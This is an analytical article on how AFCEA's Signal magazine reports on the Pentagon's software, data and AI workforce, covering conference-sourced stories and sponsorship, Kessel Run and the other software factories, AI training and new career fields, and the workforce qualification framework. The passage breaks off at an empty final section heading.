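# AFCEA Signal magazine's coverage of the Pentagon's digital and AI workforce

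## What is Signal, and how does it report on the Pentagon's workforce?

Signal is the monthly magazine of AFCEA International, an American association for people who work on military communications, cyber operations and intelligence. AFCEA stands for Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, and its members come from the armed services, civilian government, universities and the companies that sell to them. The magazine has an accompanying news site, SIGNAL Media. Both report on the US Department of Defense's persistent struggle to find, train and keep people who can write software, work with data and use artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the reports come out of conferences that AFCEA itself runs.

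AFCEA was founded in 1946. *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security*, its brochure for prospective members, lists more than 30,000 individual members, more than 1,700 corporate members and about 140 chapters. Its president, Bruce Crawford, and his predecessor, Susan Lawrence, are both retired Army lieutenant generals. For tax purposes AFCEA is a business league, the same class of non-profit as a chamber of commerce. Its fiscal 2023 tax filing, in Siviq's *Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association International*, shows 62 employees and 101 voting board members, more than a dozen of them retired generals or admirals.

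Signal is as old as its parent, AFCEA, which dates the first issue, under the title SIGNALS, to September 1946. AFCEA's *2025 Media Planner*, a price list for advertisers, puts the average combined print and digital circulation at 31,250 for fiscal 2024. The *2026 Media Planner* (2026) puts it at 33,500 for fiscal 2025. Half of the active-duty military readers are officers, and about a third of the industry readers have retired from the military or government and now do similar work for companies.

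Signal has a small reporting staff, with four people listed by AFCEA under "Editorial". Nuray Taylor, editor in chief since October 1, 2026, also covers the Navy and Marine Corps. Kimberly Underwood runs the online news and covers the Air Force and Space Force. Evan Lynch covers the Army, and Arianna Nahim writes about government and new technology and helps cover AFCEA's conferences. Other staff edit and lay out the pages. Sandra Jontz, a vice president and former war correspondent for the newspaper Stars and Stripes, oversees both editorial and advertising. Conferences are useful to a staff of four that has to fill a magazine and a news site, because a reporter can hear half a dozen senior officials in one place.

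### The offices in the stories

Signal's 2026 articles call the Pentagon the Department of War, or DOW. The magazine's workforce stories often mention offices such as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, and the Chief Information Officer (CIO), who is in charge of the cyber workforce plan. According to DoW CIO's *Cyber Workforce Strategy*, the CIO's office drew up that plan with the Joint Staff, Cyber Command and the services. DoW CIO's *Cyber Workforce Management* includes data, AI and software engineering jobs in the cyber workforce, so a story about "cyber talent" may also be about AI staff.

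The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) is responsible for "providing and running the department's secure systems and networks", according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. The armed services recruit and train most of this workforce, and the Army, Navy and Air Force departments each have their own CIO. Cyber Command, which conducts operations in cyberspace, draws its people from the services.

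### From podium to page

In a typical conference story, an official speaks at an AFCEA event and a Signal reporter writes up the remarks, ending with a line disclosing the connection. SIGNAL Media's *2026 Cyber Workforce Summit* (2026) collects the four stories of this kind from the summit, held March 24–26, 2026, at the National Defense University in Washington.

The Pentagon CIO's office, which Signal covers, and AFCEA, which publishes Signal, put on the summit together. The CIO hosted the first one with AFCEA's support, according to an events notice from CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. AFCEA hosted the second, with the CIO's office as its partner. In *Cyber Workforce Summit Unites Military, Government, and Industry Leaders to Advance Readiness* (2026), the DoW CIO's office said its experts would speak and directed requests for interviews with its officials to AFCEA's web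 page. AFCEA's *Cyber Workforce Summit* announces a third for April 2027, again with the CIO and the university.

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, the director of DISA, opened the 2026 summit. AFCEA's *Agenda* (2026) lists a 45-minute slot for him, with "readiness revolution" in the title. SIGNAL Media's article on the session, *Cyber Force 'Blows Up' Conventional Hiring Process*, describes DISA's practice of taking technical experts to job fairs along with the personnel staff. Stanton is its only source. He reported 47 conditional job offers at one event and 32 new staff within three weeks. On that basis, the article presents his claim as a finding, stating in the reporter's own voice that the approach "has already proven to be effective". His numbers may be accurate, but one event without a comparison to the old process cannot prove that the approach works.

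Two of the other stories also have a single source. *Pentagon Unveils New Talent Management Strategy* reports a keynote by Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, on a plan to develop specialists for Cyber Command. *J-6 CIO Reports More Competition in Cyber Domain Than Any Other* summarizes an address by Lt. Gen. David Isaacson, the Joint Staff's chief information officer (CIO), as a list of what the work now demands, such as agility and technical mastery, but gives no figures on how many people have those qualities. The fourth story, *DOW CIO Office Promises Enterprise-Wide Cyber Talent Management System*, covers a panel of four CIOs and deputies from the services, moderated by Mark Gorak, who works for the Pentagon's CIO.

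All four stories end with the same two sentences. The first names AFCEA as host and the CIO's office and the university as partners. The second reads, "SIGNAL Media is the official media of AFCEA International." This is a proper disclosure, and it is clear to any reader who reaches the bottom of the page.

Signal also conducts its own interviews. A few weeks after the summit, it interviewed Stanton for SIGNAL Media's *Fresh Efforts Ease Hiring Issues at DISA*, which is much more detailed than the keynote story. It covers which skills DISA wants, why its recruiters go to college graduations, and how it picks students from a federal scholarship program. Stanton is again the only official quoted, and he describes staff retention as steady without giving a rate. The number 32 also appears three times, for three different groups: the staff who joined after the first event, the outsiders among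 57 people who started on one day in late April, and the students whom DISA will choose from 800 applicants. This may be a coincidence, but a follow-up question during the interview could have settled it.

SIGNAL Media also draws on such interviews in later articles. In a feature on Sutton's plans, it used an exclusive April 2025 interview with Gen. Timothy Haugh, then head of Cyber Command, to trace the origin of one of the new centres.

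Opinion pieces come from outside the newsroom. SIGNAL Media runs a monthly column, *Disruptive by Design*, and takes guest blogs from people with expertise in the field. AFCEA offers its younger members a chance to write the column as a membership benefit. For longer contributions, SIGNAL Magazine's *SIGNAL Writers Guide* asks for programme managers, technical experts and others "involved in the technology or project", and excludes public affairs departments. This rule gets readers closer to the work than a press office would, but it also favours authors with a stake in the project. Anyone who needs official clearance must get it before submitting, so a serving officer with a serious complaint about a programme would first have to get it past the chain of command.

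### Who pays

AFCEA took in $26.1 million in fiscal 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association*. None of it came from donations, and 91 percent came from "program services", the tax form's term for what a non-profit earns from its own activities. Conferences and meetings are the largest of those activities by cost, accounting for $10.8 million of the $23.0 million AFCEA spent in fiscal 2023. Signal's part in the business is to sell companies several ways to reach its readers.

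| What a company can buy | 2025 price | 2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| Full-page colour advertisement, one issue | $9,350 | $9,800 |
| Print sponsorship of the Cyber Edge section, one issue | $8,900 | $9,350 |
| Two-page feature article on a topic of its choice | $15,750 | $16,500 |
| One-hour webinar on a topic of its choice | $15,750 | $16,500 |
| 20-minute video interview with an executive | $6,500 | $6,825 |

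The Cyber Edge, Signal's section on cyber technology, appears in print four times a year. A sponsor gets its logo on the introduction page, a full-page advertisement inside the section, and the contact details of people who download it. For the paid feature, AFCEA supplies a professional writer who interviews the paying company's experts. A member of Signal's staff moderates the webinar, and a Signal journalist conducts the video interview. Underwood, who directs the online news, has hosted more than 100 webinars and a dozen videos with company executives, so at least some of the people who report the news also present the commercial work.

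AFCEA's rules separate paid content from ordinary news. *Sponsored Content* sets out what the association will print for money and allows it to reject anything false or misleading. Under the writers' guide, promotional articles go to the advertising department. Once AFCEA accepts a paid piece, the advertiser has the final say over it. Neither planner gives advertisers any say over the ordinary news.

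Workforce training is a market for Signal's advertisers. In a 2020 reader survey that AFCEA still cites to advertisers, 32 percent were evaluating or buying training, education or certification, the same share as for cloud services. The magazine's 2026 calendar includes "Cyber Workforce Training" as a theme, and advertisers can book space to match.

AFCEA also provides training and helps employers recruit. Sessions at its conferences count towards the continuing education that holders of cybersecurity certificates need, and in 2025 companies could pay $18,000 to $22,000 to support the online channels that carry those sessions. Government and military staff attend the main conferences free. The association runs career fairs, and employers hire at its events, so when Signal reports that DISA is hiring at them, it is describing a service that its own publisher provides. Stanton told the summit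 audience that his recruiters were in the building, and later said that they would also recruit at TechNet Cyber, AFCEA's June conference in Baltimore.

### Access, and what it leaves out

AFCEA's brochure calls the result "unbiased, informed journalism". "Informed" is easier to defend than "unbiased". Few general newspapers would report on four services' information chiefs discussing personnel databases. Signal does, and it records names and dates, which makes its coverage useful later. For example, Gorak told the panel that he would commit to a single talent system for the whole department, then added "pending my boss's priorities". Signal printed both the commitment and the condition, so anyone at the 2027 summit can ask what became of it.

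GovCIO, another trade outlet, covered the same panel, which allows a rough check on Signal's account. Its article, *Service CIOs Push for One Cyber Talent Platform Across DOW*, also reported the promise but left out the remark about the boss. It quoted Leonel Garciga, the Army's CIO, mocking the department for letting every service build its own system: "Let's grow up and do this the right way." Signal called the discussion candid but omitted that quote. It instead quoted Garciga on the Army's transformation and on his prediction that some defensive jobs will stop counting as cyber roles. These differences look like ordinary selection, but a reader who had only Signal's version would think the panel more harmonious than it was.

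The larger gap is that all eight people quoted in the four summit stories held official posts. No former employee explains why they left, and no outside researcher or auditor comments on the plans. Signal also leaves out context. Its headline used the word "unveil" for the Pentagon's Cyber Command plan in March 2026, but the department had released the plan the previous November. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon releases ‘revised’ plan to boost cyber talent, ‘domain mastery’* (2025) described it then as an altered version of a Biden-era initiative and "light on details". Those two facts would have helped readers judge Sutton's speech, but Signal's account omits both.

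None of the four stories uses the outcome figures available on AFCEA's own website. *Forging the Future* (2026), a Department of Defense slide deck posted there, gives an average vacancy rate of 15.25 percent for civilian cyber jobs and an average time to hire of 75 days. These are the department's own numbers and need checking like any others, but they cover the whole civilian cyber workforce, whereas Stanton's 47 offers came from one afternoon of recruiting.

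Conference reporting can include bad news, but usually only when an official has chosen to mention it. At an earlier TechNet Cyber, SIGNAL Media reported that a hiring freeze had kept three newly hired data experts from joining the task force that was waiting for them, after the official concerned told reporters about it.

AFCEA lists Cyberstar as the premier sponsor of the 2026 summit. Cyberstar's software tracks the qualifications of the military's cyber workforce, so the company has an interest in a department-wide talent system. Signal's story about Gorak's promise does not mention Cyberstar or recommend any product, and GovCIO reported the same promise, so there is no sign that the sponsorship shaped the article. But the disclosure at the end of the story covers only the host and its partners, so readers have to check the event's website to find out which companies paid for it.

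## Did software factories such as Kessel Run give the military its own coders?

A software factory is a military unit that builds and updates its own software, using the methods of commercial technology companies. The Air Force started its first one, Kessel Run, in Boston in 2017, and the Army and the Marine Corps later opened factories in Austin, Texas. These units did teach service members to code, and some of their products spread to dozens of bases. The services had much more trouble keeping the new coders in coding jobs, and in 2025 Kessel Run's commander handed the coding to contractors.

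Signal has covered the software factories since at least 2019, mostly through the officers who ran them. Its articles are useful on what the software did and how the Army picked its coders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots 'Back to the Future,' as Some Cry Foul* (2025) is a better source on what became of trained coders, because its reporter also interviewed people who had left.

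### How Kessel Run turned airmen into coders

The Air Force had traditionally paid contractors for software and often waited years for it. Kessel Run grew out of a failed contractor project to modernize the air operations centres, where staff plan and direct air campaigns. "Basically, Congress told us to figure something new out," Adam Furtado of Kessel Run told SiliconANGLE (2018). *Making the Kessel Run* (Aroune, Hollister and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School case study, concludes that the Air Force cared more about being able to build software itself than about saving money.

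Airmen joined Kessel Run on six-month assignments. According to Hanscom Air Force Base's *Kessel Run hits hyperdrive* (2018), they spent a short time in Boston and then went to Washington, San Francisco or Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work beside professionals contracted to train them. They then returned to Boston to build software with other airmen who had finished the same training. The main contractor, Pivotal, used pair programming, in which two people work on the same code, so a novice learns while helping to build something the Air Force needs. About 70 airmen were on the project by April 2018.

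Nobody at Kessel Run wore a uniform. Ken Kato, one of its first hires, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was partly for security, since the office was in a shared building, and partly so that a junior airman would feel free to disagree with an officer.

A team began by sitting with the people who would use the software. It then built a small working version, released it, collected complaints and revised it, usually in rounds of one to four weeks. Developers, security specialists and the staff who run the software belonged to the same team, an arrangement known as DevSecOps. Kessel Run also had a continuous authority to operate, a standing security approval that removes the need for a new one with every release.

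The best-known product is Jigsaw, which plans flights for the tankers that refuel other aircraft in the air. *Changing The Story*, an article from DVIDS, the military's own media service, reports that the task used to take six people eight hours with magnets and markers on a whiteboard, and that with Jigsaw one person could do it in three hours on a touch screen. If all six worked the full eight hours, the labour fell from 48 hours to three.

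Better plans can also save fuel, because fewer tankers have to fly. *Software Wins Modern Wars*, an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, credits Kessel Run and its offshoots together with saving millions of dollars, so Jigsaw's own share is unknown. Jigsaw's long use is firmer evidence of its value. It had been in service at the 609th Air Operations Center since 2017, according to AFCENT, the Air Force command for the Middle East, and Kessel Run delivered it to NATO forces in October 2021, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center.

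Kessel Run's own figures for speed are impressive but hard to compare. It reported an average of about four and a half months from concept to use, and a fall in "lead time" from five years to three and a half days. The lead time presumably covers only the delivery of a finished change, since three and a half days is too short to design and build a new product. Aroune and colleagues repeated these figures and examined one project themselves, which went from idea to operation in 88 days. With only one project and four interviews, they could not check the average, but they confirmed that Kessel Run could deliver in under three months.

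### Signal on the Air Force factories

Signal at first covered Kessel Run for its software and paid little attention to its staff. In 2019, *DARPA Offers Advanced Planning System to the Air Force* described a mission-planning tool that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had developed with Northrop Grumman and BAE. Craig Lawrence, the DARPA manager in charge, told Signal that the tool could enter regular use in the operations centres only if Kessel Run selected it. A Kessel Run team was spending several months evaluating it. In this case, in-house software staff were useful for judging what contractors had built.

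A later article, *Air Force to Widely Deploy Force Generation, ACE Tool*, covered C2IMERA, a Kessel Run product that shows commanders the state of their bases. Gen. Mark Kelly, the head of Air Combat Command, had ordered all his bases to use it. Most of the article consists of praise from Kelly, Kessel Run's commander, the program manager and a spokesperson. The adoption figures are more informative, because some 30 of the 40 bases that already had the tool were outside Kelly's command and had adopted it without his order.

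Signal covered LevelUp Code Works, a San Antonio software factory that builds tools for Cyber Command, by reporting its director's talk at an AFCEA lunch. In *Putting Cyber Software First*, the director, Lt. Col. John Priestly, described a downtown office for up to 160 people, where staff wore civilian clothes and planned their work in three-month blocks. He said that all six completed blocks had helped cyber units but that secrecy prevented him from saying how, so readers have only his word that the factory was succeeding.

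Platform One supplies other military software teams with shared tools, so that each team does not have to build its own. In *Platform One Goes Secret* (2024), Signal interviewed Platform One's leader, Lt. Col. Brian Viola, and two colleagues. They described a library of about 1,300 security-hardened software packages and a plan to extend it to secret and top-secret networks. Seven years after Kessel Run introduced DevSecOps to the Air Force, Maj. Camdon Cady, Platform One's chief of operations, said that most people across the Defense Department were still not using it.

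### Soldiers in Austin

Signal's coverage of the Army included much more about the coders themselves. Its main source was Vito Errico, who was planning the Army Software Factory as a major in July 2020 and directing it as a lieutenant colonel two years later. In *Army Futures Command Builds Software Factory*, Errico argued that soldiers in a future war might lose contact with headquarters and have no contractors nearby, so they would have to diagnose and fix software themselves. Army Futures Command's *AFC announces 'Software Factory' in Austin* (2020), published the same day as Errico's call with reporters, gave a similar reason for creating the factory.

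The Army searched its personnel systems for soldiers with an aptitude for software, and Errico urged others to ask the officers who manage their postings. Applicants then competed for places, according to Thompson (2021) in *Army Software Factory's second cohort gears up for Phase 2 of program*. The Space Force also tested for existing skill, requiring every candidate for its own coding course to take a coding assessment, and chose 25 people out of 400, as Garavito reported in *Coding the future*.

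Errico planned to start with groups of about 30 for six months and work up to 200 people for three years. The first group began in the classroom, with Austin Community College as a partner, and had moved on to practical work by July 2021, according to Thompson's *Inaugural Army Software Factory Soldiers reflect on program strengths, impacts* (2021). In 2022, the factory had soldiers from about 50 career fields and typically kept them for three years, according to Signal's *Soldiers Supply Secure Software Solutions*. It trained them in design, product management, application engineering and platform engineering (maintaining the systems that applications run on). One of the platform engineers was a combat medic who had taught himself to code.

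The Army adds skill identifiers to these soldiers' records so that commanders can find software developers when they want them. Errico predicted that demand for these soldiers would grow. He may have been right, but Signal could not have tested the prediction in 2022, because the first group had arrived in January 2021 and was only partway through its three years. A skill identifier does not oblige the Army to give a soldier another software job.

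The factory had put eight applications into use by then. The most successful one sorts the lists of parts that soldiers must find in Army warehouses. A team built it in 99 days, and Errico said it saved about 3,500 soldier hours a day across the Army. Signal put the old workload at 20 hours a day, apparently for an average warehouse. To save 3,500 hours, the application would have had to eliminate all of that work in 175 warehouses. Signal did not report how many warehouses were using it, so readers could not check the total.

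The Marine Corps started its own factory as a pilot in March 2023 and put it alongside the Army's. MilitarySpot's *Marine Corps Launches Software Factory*, a reprint of the Corps's announcement, describes a three-year program. Marines spend three months learning the basics, then work one-to-one with experts from industry, and spend the final 24 months building software for the Corps. Those who complete the work with industry experts receive the job code for application developers, 0673. The Corps also assigned the pilot to work out a career path for technical experts, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Software Factory Overview*, and it had good reason to after what had happened at Kessel Run.

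### After the posting ended

Bryon Kroger, who helped found Kessel Run and left in 2019, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the six-month assignments meant replacing half the staff twice a year. Some airmen came on three-year postings, but afterward, Kroger said, "they would go somewhere else and not do software ever again." The Air Force had no career path for them. He said that pairing helps programmers learn faster, but that they still need years to gain experience. The commander and senior staff also changed every two years.

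Kroger now runs Rise8, a company that develops military software, so he has a commercial reason to prefer contractors. But he was criticizing a system he had helped design, and he blamed some of the trouble on his own early decisions. Brian Beachkofski, who commanded Kessel Run from 2020 to 2022, was prouder of its record. He too said it was drifting from its methods by the time he left, mainly because of cuts to the training budget.

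While Kessel Run was losing its coders, other units were copying it. By November 2018 the Pentagon was using its playbook to guide the other services, an Air Force official told an AFCEA lunch (Williams, 2019, *Introducing Kessel Run to DOD*). The Department of Defense's case study *Kessel Run, the Future of Defense Acquisition Is #AgileAF* (2019) called Kessel Run "the new standard of military acquisition excellence". By January 2022 the Air Force had 17 software factories, according to Heck's *New DAF software factory aims to digitally transform AFRL*.

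Senior leaders' support was less steady than that growth suggests. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, announced his resignation in September 2021. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chief Software Officer* page, his "final straw" was weakening support for the technology needed to link all the services' forces in battle. By August 2022 the Air Force was reconsidering how to organize its factories. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, wanted them to do less. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Hangar 18 Accelerates Aircraft Repair with Rapid Data Exchange*, he said they were suited to upgrading the air operations centres and maintaining software already in weapons. The Department of Defense has also acknowledged that inconsistent funding limits how far the factories can expand.

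### Kessel Run hands the coding to contractors

Col. Richard Lopez took over Kessel Run in 2022. Before he reorganized it, airmen, Air Force civilians and contractors wrote code in the same teams, and the Air Force paid the contractors by the hour. In March 2025 Lopez told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a single company would become responsible for each group of products, with government engineers managing the work. He expected better performance and clearer accountability, and said industry had been asking for the change. The Air Force would still own the code, and its engineers would still work with the companies every day.

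A senior engineer who had worked at Kessel Run since 2019 called the plan a return to the way the Pentagon had always bought software, which had usually produced software unfit for its purpose. The engineer spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions. Beachkofski thought the old arrangement had worked because its government product managers answered to the people using the software, whereas a conventional program manager mostly checks cost and schedule. Under the old hourly contracts, he said, the government and the companies had the same interests.

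Kroger thought that Kessel Run was failing by 2022 and that Lopez was right to have companies write the software, because the Air Force could not wait years to develop its own programmers. But he suspected that Lopez had wrongly blamed the culture and the permanent staff for the failure. He also warned that the new model would need government managers who knew enough about software to write good contracts. A manager who gives a company a fixed list of requirements gets the same results as before, even if the company works through the list in short sprints. The anonymous engineer doubted that Kessel Run had such managers and said that very few people knew what the contracts should look like.

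This is the weak point in Lopez's plan, which depends on officials who understand how software gets made. Many airmen had learned that on the mixed teams. Companies wanted the change, but that does not show that it will produce better software.

Kessel Run still has airmen who write software, however. On February 5, 2026, its parent organization launched a training pipeline for airmen with the specialty code 1D7X4P, the code for software developers. Blumenstein (2026), in *C3BM launches software developer student pipeline*, explains that they earn the code at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi and then receive orders to Kessel Run or one of two related units. Instructors grade each airman from one to four, and the stronger ones finish sooner. Airmen already working there as developers can also attend.

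The code gives the Air Force a way to identify its developers, which should make it easier to post them to software jobs more than once. It is unclear whether the Air Force will do so, since the announcement covers only their training. It is also unclear how much software these airmen will write at Kessel Run now that companies have taken over its products. Kessel Run was also giving its staff hands-on experience with AI to speed up software delivery, according to a notice Edwards Air Force Base published in June 2026.

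### Programmers or informed buyers?

Kroger wanted Kessel Run to give the Air Force more "educated buyers," officials who have coded enough to challenge a contractor's engineering and design. If he is right, the military can get good software from contractors without a large corps of its own programmers.

Supporters of uniformed coders reply that contractors will not always be within reach. A writer in the Marine Corps Gazette (2025) argued that software engineers near the front could fix vulnerable code and change the algorithms that help commanders make decisions. Errico had made a similar case to Signal in 2020. Yet none of the Army applications that Signal described in 2022 required a programmer on a battlefield, though they may have been well worth building. They sorted warehouse lists, advertised jobs to reservists and helped squad leaders keep in touch with their soldiers.

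Kessel Run's work during the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan is a stronger example. Beachkofski said its staff rapidly expanded a mission-planning application called Slapshot to help more than 123,000 people leave safely. The episode supports having a team that can change software in a crisis without first negotiating a contract, though it does not show that the programmers must be in uniform, since Kessel Run's teams included civilians and contractors.

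Soldiers who code may also understand their users better. Errico said that other bases asked for the warehouse application after seeing it at Fort Hood, which is some support for this. But a soldier can supply that knowledge without writing the code. Lt. Col. Kenton Satterwhite, an infantry officer who says he was no software expert, leads six of the factory's teams and translates between its developers and senior Army leaders (Fath, 2026, *Infantry officer finds new mission at Army Software Factory*).

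Kroger's plan would use short postings to train educated buyers. Airmen would spend six months building an application beside experienced contractors and then move to an office that buys software. Six months is too short to make a good programmer, but it may be enough to teach a future buyer what to ask. The Air Force would have to make sure that those airmen went on to buying jobs, and it had failed to make sure that its coders went on to coding jobs.

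## How does the Pentagon teach AI and define digital jobs?

The Pentagon now wants nearly all of its three million staff to use AI, though most will never write software. It has to teach the whole workforce, train a smaller number of specialists, and keep records of who can do what. News coverage often fails to separate these tasks, although progress on one can hide a lack of progress on another. By mid-2026 about half of the staff were using AI, and the services had created new careers for AI and robotics specialists. But the Pentagon had still not decided what qualifies someone for an AI job, and its counts of people in such jobs were unreliable.

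### Teaching everyone

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's generative AI platform, which gives staff a chatbot and other tools for writing, summarizing and answering questions. The CDAO launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and more than a million people used it in just over a month, according to Highland in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. It can handle sensitive but unclassified material, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department's AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in roughly a year. National Guard Magazine's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (2026), which carried those figures, listed ChatGPT and xAI's tools as already on the platform. But in August Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told an AFCEA summit that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were still to come. Stanley is more likely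 to be right because he runs the platform.

Some of the training comes from the companies that supply the tools. On July 23, 2026, Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma held a workshop on writing prompts and building AI agents. The agents were simple assistants that answer questions from a single document, such as the rules on uniforms. Instructors reminded attendees that they were still responsible for checking the output. Every seat was filled, and a Google representative called it the company's best-attended in-person workshop for the department. Highland, an officer in the wing based at Tinker, reported the turnout and enthusiasm but not what attendees were able to do afterward.

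The CDAO offered general lessons well before GenAI.mil. Its Digital On-Demand programme opened an MIT learning library to all military and civilian staff, MeriTalk reported. The CDAO's *DoW Digital Workforce* advertises a three-day course for leaders.

In Signal's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026), Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney said the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had beginner, middle and top tiers of AI training and was exploring courses that AI would tailor to each person. He also said analysts would one day build their own agents. Signal did not report what each tier teaches, how many people had finished one, or whether anyone has to pass a test to move up.

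The Air Force had described a similar plan some years earlier. Signal's *The Department of the Air Force Considers the Role of AI* reports a talk in which Winston Beauchamp, then the department's deputy CIO, said it intended to give everyone basic AI knowledge and develop deeper skills where the work requires them. The article dates the talk to November 16 without a year, but it was probably 2023. The article mentions large language models, which few officials discussed before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and November 16 fell on a weekend in 2024 and 2025. It doesn't name any courses or targets.

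The National Guard's headquarters has loosely defined AI literacy as understanding the basic concepts and being able to use the tools in one's own job, and it leaves the teaching to the states. In Pennsylvania, Lt. Col. Kelly Ihme built a beginners' course from training she had given to faculty, and by June 2025 she was running about two workshops a month for Guard units around the country. Michigan held a three-day course, with two days for leaders and one for hands-on practice. Leaving the teaching to the states gets training started quickly, but what a Guardsman learns about AI then depends on whether someone like Ihme works nearby.

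The Marine Corps has tried to organize the work centrally. In September 2025 its AI lead, Capt. Christopher Clark, said its training command was finishing a plan to teach the entire Corps about data and AI. The Corps had also sent "digital transformation teams" to a combat force in North Carolina, a logistics command in Georgia and its headquarters for the Pacific. According to DefenseScoop's *How the Marine Corps is moving to upskill its workforce on AI* (2025), the teams build AI tools for those commands and report back on the policies and equipment needed. They may also teach Marines as they work, but teaching is not their main job.

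None of these accounts includes a test of what people learned. The closest evidence is stories about time saved. Capt. Andrew Ward of the Pennsylvania Guard, who took Ihme's course, told National Guard Magazine that GenAI.mil could review 20 personnel packets in five minutes, a task that used to take three hours. That is 15 seconds a packet, which leaves no time for the checking that Ward said was necessary. A better sign of learning comes from Oklahoma, where Staff Sgt. Herbert Hailey took a state-run AI course and then built a tool that finds soldiers eligible for long-service awards. But Hailey was already an IT specialist, so his success is weak evidence of what the course would do for others.

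Instructors could easily test whether the course helps students catch AI errors. They could give students an AI-written summary with errors before and after the course, and count how many errors they caught each time.

### New careers in uniform

The services have also created jobs for people who will spend their careers on AI or robotics. In December 2025, DefenseScoop (2025) described the Army's new field for AI and machine learning officers (code 49B). Serving officers can apply through the Army's ordinary programme for changing fields, and a strong technical or academic background helps. Earlier that year, the Army had set up a robotics technician specialty to give brigades and special forces groups their own experts. The technicians' duties include teaching others about AI.

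The Navy created its robotics warfare specialist rating, an enlisted job category, in February 2024. It planned to fill the rating first with active-duty sailors who already worked with robotic systems. The U.S. Navy's official job standard, *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026), covers planning missions, operating vehicles and sensors, maintaining them and analysing the results. These sailors will mostly operate and repair autonomous machines whose software is developed elsewhere.

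Signal appears not to have run a story on either the 49B field or the Navy rating. The second omission is odd because the head of the Navy, Adm. Lisa Franchetti, previewed the rating in a keynote at WEST 2024, which AFCEA co-hosts. USNI News' *Navy introduces new robotics warfare specialist rating* (2024) reported it the same day. A reader who relied on Signal for news about digital careers would have missed two of the clearest commitments the services have made, since a career field gives people a career path after their first posting. Kessel Run's early coders had no such field, though the Air Force now has a specialty for software developers.

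### From a list of tasks to a qualification

Career fields differ between services. The Cyber Workforce Framework (DCWF) is the Pentagon's attempt at a common language for all of them and for civilians. It describes jobs by the work people do, whatever their rank or title. Each work role has a three-digit code, a list of tasks, and a list of the knowledge, skills and abilities those tasks require. A manager can assign up to three roles to one post. DoW CIO's *An Introduction to DoW Cyber Workforce Management* (2025) divides the lists into "core" items, without which a person will probably fail at the job, and "additional" items, which matter less or not at all.

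The Pentagon's workforce board approved 11 data and AI roles in September 2022 and 8 software engineering roles in January 2023, according to the DoW CIO. The full framework had 76 roles by 2026. The list below gives the newer roles as they appear in *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a set of slides from the CIO's office.

| Group | Office in charge | Work roles |
|---|---|---|
| Data and AI | CDAO | Data analyst, data scientist, data steward, data operations specialist, data architect, data officer, AI/machine learning specialist, AI test and evaluation specialist, AI risk and ethics specialist, AI adoption specialist, AI innovation leader |
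| Software engineering | Under secretary for research and engineering | Software developer, systems security analyst, user interface designer, user experience designer, DevSecOps specialist, software/cloud architect, software test and evaluation specialist, product manager |

Under this system, for example, the AI innovation leader (code 902) is supposed to draw up an organization's plan for AI and lead policy on its use, according to the short definitions on the DoD Cyber Exchange, the Pentagon's website for cyber staff. The site's *Core KSATs* lists core tasks that fit the role: designing an AI adoption strategy, advising senior managers on risk, planning how to recruit and train AI staff, and overseeing the budget. The leader must also know the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and eight subjects that the framework requires of everyone, such as computer networks and cloud services.

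After taking the post, the leader has nine months to earn a "foundational" qualification at the basic, intermediate or advanced level. This can be a degree, a training course or a commercial certificate, though experience sometimes counts instead. The qualification must cover at least 70 percent of the role's core content. Within twelve months of starting, the leader must also show on the job that they can do the work to the employing organization's standard. After that, they must complete 20 hours of further training a year.

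An AI innovation leader could not yet complete this process in September 2025, because the list of approved qualifications from DoD (2025) covered only IT, cybersecurity and "enabler" roles. The CDAO was still working on its list for data and AI. Isnor gives February 15, 2028 as the date for foundational qualifications in data/AI and software engineering. By then the AI roles will be more than five years old, and the skills the board had in mind in 2022 may be somewhat outdated.

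A finished list can still be undemanding. The Pentagon accepts a single 40-hour course, Cyber 101, as the foundational qualification for all 14 enabler roles at all three levels. These roles include lawyers, instructors, programme managers and executives. One week of teaching seems unlikely to cover 70 percent of the core content of all those jobs.

AI may also become required knowledge for every cyber worker. In December 2025, none of the eight universal subjects concerned AI. In November 2026, Mark Gorak of the CIO's office discussed plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" in cybersecurity staff training (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

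### Using AI to match courses to jobs

Matthew Isnor, who runs cyber workforce development for the CIO, said his team had been using spreadsheets and focus groups to decide whether a course covers 70 percent of a role. In August 2026, at AFCEA's TechNet Augusta conference, he unveiled the Curriculum Alignment Tool. It uses AI to compare courses and certificates with the framework's work roles and to recommend a proficiency level for each match.

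Isnor said the tool would cut a process of three or four months to a couple of weeks, according to Signal's *Office of the DOW CIO Unveils Brand-New AI-Enabled Online Platform* (2026). He also warned of a massive backlog. The tool had gone live that week, so the time saving was a forecast. Signal's description of the tool as "guaranteeing" that courses meet official standards is too strong. If the AI wrongly matches a course to a role, people will hold a qualification in subjects they never studied.

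Signal also missed some relevant history, which Isnor had presented at AFCEA's own workforce summit five months earlier. According to his slides, the office retired a previous AI tool on July 31, 2025, and tried having human experts validate certificates instead. The slides give no reason for the change. The experts reviewed 21 cybersecurity certificates in eight weeks, and the office planned a 15-week review of 37 IT certificates. That is close to Isnor's "three-to-four-month" figure, but for 37 certificates together. Signal's coverage doesn't make clear whether the promised two weeks would cover a batch of that size or a single course.

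### Counting the specialists

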